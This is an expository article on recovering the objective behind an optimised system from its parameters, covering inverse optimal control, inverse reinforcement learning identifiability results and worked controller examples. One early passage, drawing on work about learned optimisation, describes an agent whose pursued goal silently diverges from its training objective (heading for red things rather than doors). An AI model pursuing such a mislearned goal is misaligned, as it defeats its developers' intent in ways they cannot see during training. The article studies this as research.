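# Inferring an Optimised System's Objective from Its Parameters

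## The inference problem and the comparison with inverse reinforcement learning

Inferring an optimised system's objective from its parameters means working out, from the finished system alone, what measure of success shaped it or what goal it pursues. The system may be a trained neural network, a tuned controller or an evolved organism. Kalman posed a version of the problem in control theory in 1964, asking for all the performance indices under which a given control law is optimal. The general form is called *inverse optimisation*, which Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes as inferring the objectives that would make observed decisions optimal or nearly optimal. The machine learning branch, *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), infers a reward function from a policy or from examples of behaviour.

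Suppose that a stranger receives a small heating controller with no documentation. When it is plugged in, the room settles at 20 degrees. The device contains a single number, −0.5. Every minute it measures how far the room is from 20 degrees, multiplies the gap by that number, and puts out that much heating or cooling. The stranger would like to know what its maker wanted to minimise, which was presumably discomfort and perhaps also the fuel bill, and how the maker weighed one against the other.

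Most of the vocabulary fits this case. *Parameters* are the adjustable values that determine what a system does, such as the gain of 0.5 here, the weights in a neural network, or the genome in an organism. An *objective* is any measure that ranks results, such as the squared temperature gap plus twice the squared heating. The *environment* is whatever the system acts on and how it responds. Here, it is the room, which warms by one degree for each unit of heating. A *policy* is the rule that determines what the system does in each situation, or the probability of each action, and "correct half the gap" is a complete policy.

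A *reward function* gives a number for each step of behaviour, for instance one that falls with the chill and the fuel used in that minute. Researchers usually assume that an agent maximises the sum of these numbers over time. A *discount factor* shrinks the later terms of the sum. At 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of the same reward now, and a reward two steps away for 81%. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, follow most of the field in combining the possible states, the actions, the environment's responses, the reward and the discount factor into one object, the Markov decision process. A *utility function* gives a number for each outcome or whole history, higher for those an agent prefers. A chess player might put a win at 1, a draw at one half and a loss at 0. *Fitness* is the expected reproductive success of a genotype, scaled according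 to the model. If carriers of one variant leave 101 offspring on average for every 100 left by carriers of another, a biologist can write the two fitnesses as 1.01 and 1.

### Selection objective and pursued objective

The question "What is this system trying to minimise?" can mean two things. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system "is optimized to do" from what it "optimizes for". The *selection objective* is the measure by which the parameters were chosen, whether by training, a designer or natural selection. The *pursued objective* is the goal the system itself acts to achieve, if it has one.

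Many systems have a selection objective and no pursued one. Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The heating controller only multiplies, so it does not qualify. Their example is a bottle cap, which runs no algorithm but holds water in because a person searched for an object that would. *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, by Filan, is the source of that example and gives a second one. Removing a person's liver would lower their bank balance, and it is hard to think of anything the liver could do differently that would raise the balance much. Yet it seems wrong to call the liver an optimiser of bank balances. A system therefore does not count as an optimiser of some measure just because that measure is much higher with the system than without it.

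Where a system does pursue something, that something can differ from what selection rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The programmers reward it for reaching a door. It may come out of training heading for doors, or heading for red things, and nobody will notice which until it meets a blue door and a red object that is not a door. (The standard biological illustration is people who decide not to have children.)

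Hubinger and colleagues point out that a system's output no longer depends on the training objective once training is over. The pursued objective is therefore a fact about the current parameters, whereas the selection objective belongs to their history. The all-red mazes illustrate the difference. In them, "reach a door" and "reach something red" give the same reward on every run, so the same training process from the same starting weights would produce the same final weights under either. Inspecting those weights could not reveal which reward the programmers wrote down, but a researcher can test which objective the agent pursues by putting it in a maze with a blue door.

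That case is easy because it has two candidates and a test that separates them. Reading a pursued objective directly off the mechanism would require agreement on what to look for, and little agreement exists. Filan wanted a definition of optimisation that someone could check against source code without running it, but in a later review of the post knew of none. Hubinger, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), called optimisation "notoriously difficult to define". The explicit-search definition is precise, but its authors concede that they do not know whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

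Selection objectives can also be imprecise. *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* (Obermayer and Muckler, 1965), a report for NASA, describes how engineers worked with software that returned the optimal control law for any performance index they entered. A number of them tried one index after another until the resulting controller looked good. Two engineers of the time, Reynolds and Rynaski, admitted that "the real criterion of performance is judgment". The software did minimise the final index, and the controller is optimal for it, but the engineers selected the controller on a criterion they never wrote down. Someone who recovered the final index exactly would learn which index the engineers settled on, but not why they chose it. The same is true when someone adjusts a loss function and retrains until the model seems right.

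### Lining the problem up with IRL

Fischer (2012) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 1998 statement of the inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) problem. Given measurements of an agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body, the task is to determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. Arora and Doshi give the example of cars merging onto a freeway, where a learner tries to infer from recorded trajectories how a typical driver trades off safety against speed.

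In the parameter problem, the parameters take the place of the demonstrations, and the unknown objective takes the place of the demonstrator's reward. IRL also needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how an objective produces behaviour, such as perfect or noisy optimality. Without one, we cannot infer from "the driver braked" that "the driver cares about the gap". The counterpart in the parameter problem is an assumption about the optimisation process, for example that the maker solved for the exact best gain, that training ran until the score stopped improving, or that natural selection acted over enough generations.

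The demonstrator depends on which objective the stranger is trying to infer. If it is the pursued objective, the demonstrator is the system itself, and the comparison with IRL is close. If it is the selection objective, the demonstrator is the maker or the training process, and the stranger has exactly one demonstration, the choice of these parameters over all the others. This is the standard set-up of inverse optimisation. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) starts from a single optimal solution and defines the "inverse-feasible set" as all the objectives, within some family of candidates, for which that solution would be optimal.

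It is easy to confuse an objective that fits a system's behaviour with the reward used to train it. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) proposes applying IRL to large language models, with their outputs as the demonstrations, to reconstruct the reward behind their training. IRL recovers an objective that fits those outputs. Reading this objective as the training reward also requires assuming that training succeeded in producing behaviour that is good by that reward.

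The comparison breaks in three places, two of them to the stranger's advantage. An observer of drivers sees only the situations that came up, and Arora and Doshi note that a complete policy is usually out of reach. The owner of the parameters can feed in any situation at all, including ones that never occurred and never will. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave two algorithms for the case where the entire policy is known and one for a finite set of observed trajectories, which they called the more realistic case. With parameters in hand, the known policy becomes the realistic case. (For a large network this means that the owner can try any input, which is still a long way from trying them all.)

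The parameters also determine the internal mechanism. A lookup table and a planner could produce the same action in every situation, so observing their behaviour could not distinguish them. For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal structure. They call what perfect IRL would recover the *behavioural objective*, and observe that even a brick has one, which is to behave like a brick. Someone with access to the mechanism might be able to reject such an answer.

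The third difference puts the stranger at a disadvantage, because classical IRL takes the environment as an input and parameters come without it. The environment is the last item on Russell's list, and Arora and Doshi's account of the classical method includes fully known transition probabilities. The heating controller shows how much this matters. Suppose that the maker minimised the squared temperature gap plus *w* times the squared heating, added up over all future minutes. The unknown *w* is the weight given to fuel use relative to discomfort. Let *P* be the smallest possible value of this total when the temperature starts one degree off target.

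If one unit of heating warms the room by one degree, the best heating *u* for a gap *x* minimises *wu*² + *P*(*x* + *u*)², which gives *u* = −*x* · *P*/(*w* + *P*). A gain of 0.5 therefore requires *P* = *w*. For a one-degree gap, *P* must also equal the cost of this minute plus the cost of the half-degree that remains, so *P* = 1 + *w*/4 + *P*/4. Together these give *w* = 2. In a draughtier room, where a unit of heating yields only half a degree, the same calculation for the same gain gives *w* = 3. The price of fuel therefore can't be inferred from the gain alone, because it also depends on which room the maker had in mind.

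Inference may be easier for a system that plans ahead, since its parameters may contain a model of its surroundings. That model would be evidence of the environment as the system represents it, which may differ from the real one. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat such beliefs as another unknown. They conclude that, without further restrictions, a policy does not determine the reward, discount factor and beliefs behind it, because there are more unknowns than the policy has free numbers. For an agent with ten states and two actions, the policy consists of ten free numbers, and there are about two hundred unknowns. Knowing one part can help to infer another. In a study of professional tennis that they cite, the researchers could take the server's reward as known (1 for winning the game, 0 otherwise) and so infer what servers believed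 about their chances when serving in each direction.

### Why several objectives fit one system

Even in a known environment, a policy shows only which option scored highest, not by how much or in what units. If the controller's maker had doubled the weights on both discomfort and fuel, the ranking of gains would have been the same, and so would the chosen gain. Discounting the future can also have the same effect as a greater weight on fuel. In the room where a unit of heating yields a full degree, a maker who counted each minute at two thirds of the one before would also have chosen a gain of 0.5, but with *w* = 1. Any behaviour is optimal for an objective that is zero everywhere, a degenerate answer that Arora and Doshi say Ng and Russell first noticed. Mathematicians have since worked out which rewards share a policy under various assumptions.

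All of this assumes that the maker found the best gain. People who tune controllers by hand often stop when the controller works, and training runs end when the budget runs out. In the room where the inferred *w* was 2, a gain of 0.5 has a cost of (1 + *w*/4)/0.75 per squared degree of initial gap, and the best possible gain has a cost of (1 + √(1 + 4*w*))/2. The cost at 0.5 is within 5% of the best for every *w* from 0.8 to 4.2. A stranger who allows for a maker 5% short of perfect therefore gets a range of fuel prices, the largest about five times the smallest, instead of the single answer that follows from assuming a perfect maker.

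The stranger cannot get the 5% from the controller and has to get it from elsewhere, such as from knowledge of how such devices are made. If there is no limit on how badly the maker may have done the job, every objective is a candidate, including a cold room and a large fuel bill. Assuming a perfect maker does not help much either if the objective can take any form. Obermayer and Muckler point out that a suitable loss function makes any control system optimal, even an unstable one whose errors grow without limit, and they restrict the form of the performance index before they try to infer anything.

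## What proofs show about recovering a cost from a controller or an optimal solution

In 1964 Kalman asked which performance indices, or costs, make a given control law optimal. The question has an exact answer for a narrow class of controllers. Kalman assumed a linear system with constant coefficients, one control, a quadratic loss, and a linear controller that can measure the whole state. The *state* *x* is a list of numbers, such as an angle and a speed, and its rate of change is a weighted sum of *x* and the control *u*. The controller computes *u* = −*Kx*, where the *feedback gain* *K* holds one number for each state. The cost adds up squared deviations and squared control over all future time, with weights *q* on the state and *r* on the control. Control theorists normally require *q* to be at least zero and *r* to be positive, so that deviations never lower the cost and using control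 always raises it. Finding the best *K* for such a cost is the *linear-quadratic regulator* problem. Kalman's problem is the inverse, finding the costs for which a given *K* is best.

### One state and one gain

In a simplified model of a pole balanced upright, a single number *x* gives the pole's lean. The pole tips faster the further it leans, and the control *u* pushes it, so *x* changes at the rate *x*′ = *x* + *u*. Setting *u* = −*Kx* gives *x*′ = (1 − *K*)*x*, so any gain *K* above 1 brings the pole upright. The controller's maker wanted to minimise the total of *qx*² + *ru*² over time.

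To work backwards from *K*, let *Px*² be the smallest possible remaining cost when the lean is *x*. Cost accumulates at the rate *qx*² + *ru*², while *Px*² changes at the rate 2*Px*(*x* + *u*). These two rates add up to zero under the best control and to more than zero under any other, so the best *u* minimises their sum. This gives *u* = −(*P*/*r*)*x*, and so *P* = *rK*. Substituting these into the sum and setting the sum to zero gives *q*/*r* = *K*(*K* − 2).

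A gain of 3 gives *q*/*r* = 3. The stranger learns that the maker weighed squared lean three times as heavily as squared push, but can't tell weights of 3 and 1 from weights of 300 and 100. A gain of 1.5 gives *q*/*r* = −0.75. This controller keeps the pole up, but it isn't optimal for any cost of this form with a non-negative *q*.

Calculating the total squared lean and push shows why. From a starting lean of 1, a gain of *K* produces a total squared lean of 1/(2(*K* − 1)) and a total squared push of *K*²/(2(*K* − 1)). These totals are 1 and 2.25 for a gain of 1.5, and 0.5 and 2 for a gain of 2. The gentler controller has the larger total squared push because the pole leans for longer, so a maker who dislikes lean, push, or any mixture of the two would prefer a gain of 2.

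Kalman's general test uses the *return difference*. If we cut the feedback loop at the controller's output and inject a steady oscillation of size one, the signal passes through the system and the controller and comes back altered. The return difference is the injected signal minus the returned one. Kalman proved that a stable control law is optimal for some quadratic loss exactly when the size of the return difference is at least one at every frequency. For the pole, the square of that size at frequency *ω* is 1 + *K*(*K* − 2)/(1 + *ω*²). The amount above one equals *q*/*r* divided by 1 + *ω*², so the test also gives the ratio of the weights. With a gain of 1.5, the size falls to one half at the lowest frequencies, so the controller fails the test.

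Feedback divides the effect of small variations in a system's components by the return difference. Engineers before Kalman valued feedback mainly for reducing this effect. A controller that passes the test never amplifies it, whereas the pole controller with a gain of 1.5 doubles the effect of slow variations.

### Which costs to admit

The maker of the pole controller may have cared about something besides lean and push. If the cost can include the product *xu*, known as a cross term, then a gain of 1.5 is optimal for 1.25*x*² + 2*xu* + *u*². This cost equals 0.25*x*² + (*x* + *u*)², where *x* + *u* is the speed of the pole. A maker with this cost wanted the pole upright and disliked sudden movement but did not mind how hard the motor worked, priorities that would be reasonable for a hospital bed.

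This works because *x*² changes at the rate 2*x*(*x* + *u*), or 2*x*² + 2*xu*. Under any controller that brings the pole upright, those changes add up over all future time to minus the starting value of *x*². Adding 2*x*² + 2*xu* to a cost therefore shifts every such controller's total by the same amount, without changing their ranking. Adding it to −0.75*x*² + *u*² gives the cost above. Adding it to 3*x*² + *u*² gives 5*x*² + 2*xu* + *u*², or 4*x*² + (*x* + *u*)², so the gain of 3 has a second explanation in terms of lean and speed. Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, went beyond quadratic costs and gave necessary and sufficient conditions for two costs that accumulate over time to yield the same feedback law in a fixed system.

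The two explanations of the gain of 3 give the same gain only for this pole. For one that tips twice as fast, with *x*′ = 2*x* + *u*, the maker who weighs lean against push would raise the gain to about 4.65, while the maker who weighs lean against speed would raise it to 4. Someone who wants the objective in order to build a controller for a different system needs to know which maker it was, and can't tell from the original gain.

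Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, showed that any linear feedback without memory is optimal for some quadratic index with a cross term, meaning a product of state and control, and indicated how to construct all such indices. If the index may also contain derivatives of the control, the result extends to linear controllers that have memory or that act on a signal before any error appears. The claim that such an index exists, which Obermayer and Muckler had already made for loss functions in general, has a one-line proof. The cost (*u* + *Kx*)² is zero when *u* = −*Kx* and positive otherwise, and multiplying it out gives a quadratic with a cross term. This cost only penalises departures from the controller we started with, so we learn nothing from it.

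So whether the gain of 1.5 "has an objective" depends on which objectives we allow. If the objective can only weigh lean against push, failing Kalman's test rules out every allowed objective. But if it can also include any cross term, every controller passes, so passing is no evidence that anyone optimised the controller.

One compromise is to keep cross terms but restrict the costs to a smaller class with fewer duplicates. Jean and Maslovskaya (2024), in *Inverse optimal control problem in the non autonomous linear-quadratic case*, call the costs in their class canonical. They assume that the best path is known between every pair of states over every interval of time. After normalisation, the cost is then unique except when the problem has a product structure, meaning that it splits into separate problems. Two poles that share no motor are an example. Doubling both weights for one pole changes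 neither gain, so we can't tell from the controllers which pole the maker cared about more. When the system's coefficients do not change over time, Jean and Maslovskaya prove that uniqueness is generic, so the exceptions are rare within the class.

### More weights than gains

When a system has several states, the cost is ambiguous even without a cross term between state and control. For example, a cart with a pole on top and one motor has four states: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turning. Its controller therefore has four gains. The state cost is a symmetric four-by-four matrix *Q* with ten separate entries, four for the squares and six for the products of pairs. Even with *r* fixed at 1 to set the scale, there are only four known gains to determine ten unknown entries.

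Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026) show in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* that a linear policy with *n* states and *m* controls can determine at most *mn* cost parameters. The policy has *mn* entries, and a continuous map from a higher-dimensional space to a lower-dimensional one must send some different points to the same place. Linear terms in the cost, which might encode a nonzero target, usually give the policy a constant offset and raise the limit to *m*(*n* + 1).

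A trolley on a track shows what stays unknown. Its states are position *p* and speed *v*, the control *u* is its acceleration, and the controller computes *u* = −2*p* − 3*v*. If the cost contains only squares, the method used for the pole gives weights of 4 on *p*² and 5 on *v*², relative to 1 on *u*². But *p*² changes at the rate 2*pv*, so adding any multiple of *pv* to the cost changes every stabilising controller's total by the same amount. The weight on *pv* could therefore be anything from about −8.9 to 8.9, the range in which the cost stays non-negative. The cost has three unknown weights and the controller has only two gains, so a line of candidate costs remains. In the cart-and-pole case, additions of the same kind leave a family of costs with six free dimensions. Allowing only squares there would leave four weights to find from four gains, but equal numbers do not guarantee a unique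 answer.

Jin and colleagues prove that any two costs that reproduce the observed actions also lead to the same action at every state on the line through two observed states, on the plane through three, and so on. Further observations inside that region therefore reveal nothing more about the cost. For the cart and pole, five well-spread observations are enough to reveal the complete policy, and no further observation would narrow down the cost. Someone who has the parameters already has the complete policy, so observing the system would not help them either.

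Unlike the pole's controller, the controllers that Jin and colleagues study solve a planning problem with an explicit cost at every step, carry out the first action of the plan, and then plan again. By the internal-search definition of Hubinger and colleagues, such a controller has a pursued objective, and the weights of its cost are stored in the program. But the first action of each plan is always the same linear function of the state, plus a constant, so an engineer could replace the planner with a short list of gains that behaves identically without containing the weights. The proofs about recovering a cost from gains apply to this replacement, so they concern only a selection objective.

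### Controllers whose gain changes over time

Some tasks, like landing an aircraft or reaching for a cup, end at a fixed time. The best gain then changes as the deadline approaches, and the maker must also choose a terminal weight *F* on the final state. For the pole with *r* = 1, the same derivation gives *q* = *K*(*K* − 2) − *K*′, where *K*′ is the rate at which the gain is changing, and *F* equals the final gain. The stranger can therefore find *F* from the end of the gain schedule and *q* from the gain and its slope at any one moment. Because *q* must be the same at every moment, a gain schedule drawn by hand would almost certainly fail the check.

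A gain of 1.5 is also no longer significant here, because with *q* = 3 and no terminal weight, the best gain stays near 3 for most of a long task and then drops to zero at the deadline, passing through 1.5 on the way.

A gain that changes over time can also contain information about the environment, which was missing for the heating controller. If the system is *x*′ = *ax* + *bu*, an optimal gain schedule satisfies *K*′ = *bK*² − 2*aK* − *bq*/*r*. A schedule that varies determines all three coefficients on the right, and therefore *a*, *b* and *q*/*r*. These are the values of *a* and *b* that the maker used to calculate the schedule, which may not describe the real system.

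With several states the results are more mixed. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, assume known dynamics and a complete schedule *K*(*t*), and ask which of three cost matrices it determines: *Q* on the state along the way, *F* on the state at the end, and *R* on the controls. Multiplying all three by the same number changes nothing. If *Q* and *F* are known, *R* is unique exactly when the rows of *K*(*t*), one for each control, are linearly independent over the whole interval. (Two controls that always move in lockstep fail this condition, since the schedule gives no way to divide the expense between them.)

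If *R* is known and the system is controllable, meaning that the controls can steer it to any state, then *F* and *Q* each uniquely determine the other. In an uncontrollable system, some weights can stay undetermined because they apply to things the controls cannot influence. A thermostat, for example, would be the same however much its maker disliked cold weather outdoors.

When only *R* is known, Cao and colleagues describe the problem as generally ill-posed, and they give a sufficient condition for a unique answer, which the trolley does not meet. Adding 2*pv* to its running cost and subtracting *p*² from its terminal cost changes every controller's total by the same amount, minus the square of the starting position. The full schedule therefore leaves the same ambiguity in the cost as the two fixed gains did, however many numbers are read from it. A similar exchange between *Q* and *F*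 exists whenever there are fewer controls than states, as long as both matrices stay non-negative.

Yu and Ni (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation*, assume that the terminal weight is a known multiple of *Q*, which rules out that exchange. They then treat the dynamics as unknown and use recorded motions and controls, which provide more information than the gain alone. With one state, *x* changes at the rate (*a* − *bK*)*x*. If *x* shrinks at rate 2 when the gain is 3 and stays still when the gain is 1, then *a* and *b* must both be 1. A constant gain would have given only one equation for the two unknowns. Yu and Ni prove that if the motions and gains vary enough, and the cost meets a further computable condition, the data determine the true dynamics and the true weights up to scale, not just a model that behaves the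 same way.

They also analyse the effect of measurement noise. Errors in the recordings distort the estimated gain, which distorts the estimated dynamics and, through them, the estimated weights. If the noise is well behaved, the estimates converge on the true values as the amount of data grows, but the error bounds grow rapidly as the gain varies less. A nearly constant gain can therefore determine a cost in theory but be almost useless for estimating it.

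### When no cost fits exactly

With several controls, a controller may not be optimal for any standard cost. Suppose a drone can push itself along two axes, and for each unit of distance from its target, its controller pushes two units towards the target and one unit sideways. Jameson and Kreindler found in 1973 that for a controller to be optimal for a standard cost, certain eigenvalues, calculated from the gains and the way the controls act on the system, must be real. The sideways push makes the drone's eigenvalues complex, so no choice of weights, even negative ones, makes its controller optimal without a cross term.

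Passing that test is not enough either, because the 1973 result did not guarantee a constant, non-negative state cost. The gain of 1.5 passes with a *q* of −0.75. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (Li, Yao and Hu, 2018) added those requirements for tasks that have a deadline and a control cost fixed in advance, and turned the question into a standard feasibility computation. If no exact cost exists, the method looks for the cost that comes closest to making the observed control optimal.

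*Imputing a Convex Objective Function* (Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd, 2011) sets out a method of this kind for convex optimisation problems in general. The method uses the *Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions*, the equations that hold at a best choice. They require the slope of the objective to be zero or exactly offset by constraints that prevent further improvement. The analyst lists candidate terms for the objective and gives each an unknown weight. The method then picks the weights that minimise the total amount by which the observed choices violate the equations. When the constraints are known, this is itself a convex problem, so a computer can solve it efficiently.

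For the pole, the two terms are total squared lean and total squared push. At a gain of 3, a small increase in the gain lowers the lean total at a rate of 1/8 and raises the push total at a rate of 3/8. These effects cancel if lean has three times the weight of push, which agrees with the formula. The same calculation works for a trained network if one can compute the slope of every candidate loss at the final weights, which usually requires the training data or something close to it.

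At a gain of 1.5 both slopes are negative, −2 for lean and −1.5 for push, so no positive weights can make them cancel, but the method still returns an answer. To rule out the degenerate all-zero objective, Keshavarz and colleagues suggest fixing one weight at 1 when part of the objective is known. For this controller, the answer depends on which weight is fixed. With the weight on push fixed at 1, the violation is smallest when lean has no weight, so the maker seems to have cared only about push. Fixing the weight on lean instead makes it seem that the maker cared only about lean. The size of the remaining violation, 1.5 in the first case and 2 in the second, is a reason to doubt both answers. Keshavarz and colleagues treat large leftover violations as a sign that the assumed optimising process is a poor model of the data.

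Small violations may arise because the maker optimised imperfectly, the measurements are noisy, or the true objective lies outside the list of candidates. In one simulation, Keshavarz and colleagues modelled a consumer who chose quantities of five products at 200 different sets of prices, using a utility function built from square roots. They fitted a quadratic utility function, which could not have been the true one, and it predicted purchases at new prices with a relative error of 6%.

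In another simulation, with ten states and four controls, they fitted a simpler controller to 100 steps of a planning controller's behaviour. The running cost was given, so they had to infer only the estimate of future costs. Over 1,000 steps, the simpler controller had an average cost of 173.4, against 173.0 for the original. Jin and colleagues also found, in simulations with noisy observations, that an inferred objective predicted actions well at new states and over different planning horizons. These are good results for anyone who wants to forecast or copy a system, but they are weak evidence that the recovered objective is the maker's, because a wrong objective can predict nearly as well.

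### Many objectives with one minimum

Neuroscientists meet the same problem when they ask what the brain's learning is for. Bredenberg and Savin (2023), in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, review theories that explain changes in synapses, the connections between neurons, by some measure of performance that the changes improve. Suppose that a circuit has finished learning and its synaptic weights *W*\* minimise an objective *L*. It is tempting to conclude that *L* is what the system was minimising. But any increasing function of *L*, such as *e* raised to the power *L*, is smallest at exactly the same weights, so infinitely many objectives fit. (They show that watching the weights change would not narrow down this particular family.)

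On its own, this ambiguity is mild, because *L* and *e* to the power *L* rank all possible weights in the same order. Someone who recovered the wrong one would still know which of two circuits was better. Requiring a cost that adds up over time, as the control theorists do, removes most of the ambiguity, because the exponential of a sum over time is generally not itself a sum over time.

The harder cases are objectives that share a minimum but differ everywhere else. One is the squared distance from *W*\*, the synaptic version of (*u* + *Kx*)². Bredenberg and Savin call a theory vacuous if its objective is for the system to behave exactly as observed. Such a theory fits perfectly but simplifies nothing and predicts nothing new.

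Serious hypotheses can overlap in the same way. One proposal is that synapses change to keep a neuron's excitatory and inhibitory inputs in balance. More recent theories suggest that the balance is a by-product of circuits learning to predict their sensory input. A researcher who found the finished synapses balanced would then have evidence for both accounts. Bredenberg and Savin note that some broad classes of objective, such as learning with and without a teacher, may have distinguishable effects on plasticity. Others, such as maximising information and removing noise, can produce changes so similar that simple data will not distinguish them without an experiment designed to do so.

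## What proofs show about recovering a reward from a known policy

Many systems, such as a chess program or a delivery robot deciding which street to take, choose from a list of actions instead of computing a control signal from a gain. Inverse reinforcement learning has its own theorems about such systems. Most of these theorems assume a finite number of states and actions, a known environment, a known discount factor *γ*, and a fully known policy, which anyone with the parameters has.

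A robot vacuum, for example, is either on its dock or out on the floor. At each step it heads for one of these two places and always gets there. If it is already there, it stays put. Someone who has the vacuum's program wants to know what rewards its maker set.

### Perfect optimisers

Suppose that the vacuum always heads for the dock. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises all the rewards that make a known policy optimal. In the simplest case the reward depends only on the state. Let *R* list the reward for each state, let *P*₁ be the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy, and let *P*ₐ be the table when it takes some other action *a*. The policy is optimal exactly when, in every state and for every *a*,

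(*P*₁ − *P*ₐ)(*I* − *γP*₁)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0.

The product (*I* − *γP*₁)⁻¹*R* lists the *value* of each state, which is the total discounted reward the agent collects from there if it follows its policy. The condition therefore requires the policy's action to lead, on average, to a state at least as valuable as any other action would. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives this condition from the rule that an optimal action has the highest action value. The reward for the current state cancels because the agent receives it whichever action it takes.

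Both of the vacuum's states offer the same two destinations, so the condition reduces to *R*(dock) ≥ *R*(floor). The stranger learns that the dock's reward is at least as high as the floor's, but not how much higher it is or whether the two are equal. The degenerate zero reward always satisfies the condition, since it makes the left-hand side zero.

Ng and Russell proposed choosing, from the rewards that make the policy optimal, the one under which it beats its alternatives by the widest margin. Doubling a reward doubles the margin, so the method needs a cap on the size of rewards. The method rules out the zero reward, but the cap determines the size of the reward it chooses. For the vacuum, it sets the dock's reward to the cap and the floor's to minus the cap, whatever the maker's reward was.

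### Changes that leave every ranking alone

Some changes to a reward don't affect how it ranks policies. One such change is *potential shaping*, in which we pick any number Φ(*s*) for each state and add *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′. Suppose *γ* is 0.9 and Φ is 10 for the dock and 0 for the floor. The vacuum gets an extra 9 for moving onto the dock, loses 1 for each step it stays there, and loses 10 for leaving. If it moves onto the dock and stays for good, the later losses, after discounting, add up to 9 and cancel the gain. In general, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Adding the rate of change of *x*² to the pole controller's cost worked the same way.

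The other change, *S′-redistribution*, moves reward between the possible next states while keeping its expected value for each state and action. Suppose a machine can enter a raffle with a one-in-ten chance of winning. A reward of 10 for winning and nothing for losing has the same expected value as a reward of 1 for entering, so the two always lead to the same behaviour. S′-redistribution can also assign any reward to a transition that never happens. For example, we can't infer the reward for falling down stairs from the policy of a robot that works in a building without them.

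In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of these two changes and multiplication by a positive number turns one reward into the other.

### Why a noisy optimiser can be easier to read

A perfect optimiser with a single best action always takes it, so its policy contains no information about how bad the other actions would have been. A noisy optimiser sometimes takes those other actions, and if it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, the frequency of each mistake measures how bad it is.

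Suppose a navigation program picks one of three routes for the same daily trip. There is one state and three actions, and today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's trip. If the program is a perfect optimiser and always picks the motorway, the stranger learns that no other route has a higher reward. The rewards for the motorway, the back road and the ferry might be 10, 9 and 0, or 10, 1 and 0. Tossing a coin each day between the motorway and the ferry earns 5 on average, which is worse than always taking the back road if the back road's reward is 9, but better if it is 1.

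Now suppose the program picks the motorway with probability 0.70, the back road with 0.20 and the ferry with 0.10. Suppose also that it is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning it picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(*Q*/*T*). Here *Q* is the *action value*, the reward for the action plus the discounted value of acting optimally afterwards, and *T* is a *temperature* that sets how random the choices are. At a temperature of 1, the difference between two actions' values is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The motorway's value is therefore ln(0.70/0.20) = 1.25 higher than the back road's, and the back road's is ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.69 higher than the ferry's.

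If we set the reward for the motorway to 0, the back road has a reward of −1.25 and the ferry −1.95. We can still add the same constant to all three, but that is the only change possible. Tossing a coin each day to choose between the motorway and the ferry has an expected reward of −0.97, which is better than taking the back road every day. The program never followed either of those policies, but we can rank them from its probabilities.

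Skalse and Abate prove that this holds in general. A Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Neither changes the ranking of policies, so the policy determines the complete ranking in its own environment. They prove the same for *maximum-causal-entropy* policies, which maximise reward plus a bonus for keeping choices random. These agents take account of their own future randomness. In Skalse and Abate's example, a traveller who might miss a connection could sensibly choose a direct train over a slightly faster route with several connections, even though a perfect planner would take the faster route.

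An optimal policy determines much less, because it stays the same under any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal. Skalse and Abate prove that it can't guarantee the full ranking of policies unless there is only one state with two actions. In larger problems, the ranking can still be recovered in some cases. Suppose the navigation program uses every optimal route, and it uses both the motorway and the back road but never the ferry. Those two roads must then be equally good and the ferry worse, so a policy is better the less often it takes the ferry.

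If the stranger doesn't know the temperature, the gaps become 1.25*T* and 0.69*T*. Their ratio is still about 1.8, so the stranger can still recover the ranking. But scaling the reward gaps and the temperature by the same factor leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, so the stranger can't tell how large the gaps are. For example, the stranger could not work out how large a toll would make the back road the better choice, because that requires knowing the gap in the same units as the toll.

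Skalse and Abate show that a wrong temperature is the only error in the Boltzmann model that is certain to leave the inferred ranking intact. To identify just the best actions, it is enough that the system takes every action sometimes and its best action most often. Suppose the navigation program takes the motorway, its best route, 90% of the time and otherwise picks the back road or the ferry at random. A stranger who assumed Boltzmann rationality would correctly infer that the motorway is best, but would also conclude that the other two routes are equally good, whatever their true rewards.

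The probabilities can't show that the assumption was wrong. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out, any policy that gives every action some probability is the maximum-entropy policy for some reward. If the agent really chooses in another way, the calculation still returns a definite reward, which need not be the agent's. (The problem is worse when nothing at all is known about how rational the agent is.)

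### From stored action values to a reward

Some programs store action values instead of probabilities. If a maximum-entropy agent gives randomness a weight of *λ*, which plays the part of the temperature, the value of a state is *V*(*s*) = *λ* ln Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/*λ*), where the sum runs over its actions. An action value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so subtracting the latter leaves the reward:

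*r*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *γ* E[*V*(*s*′)].

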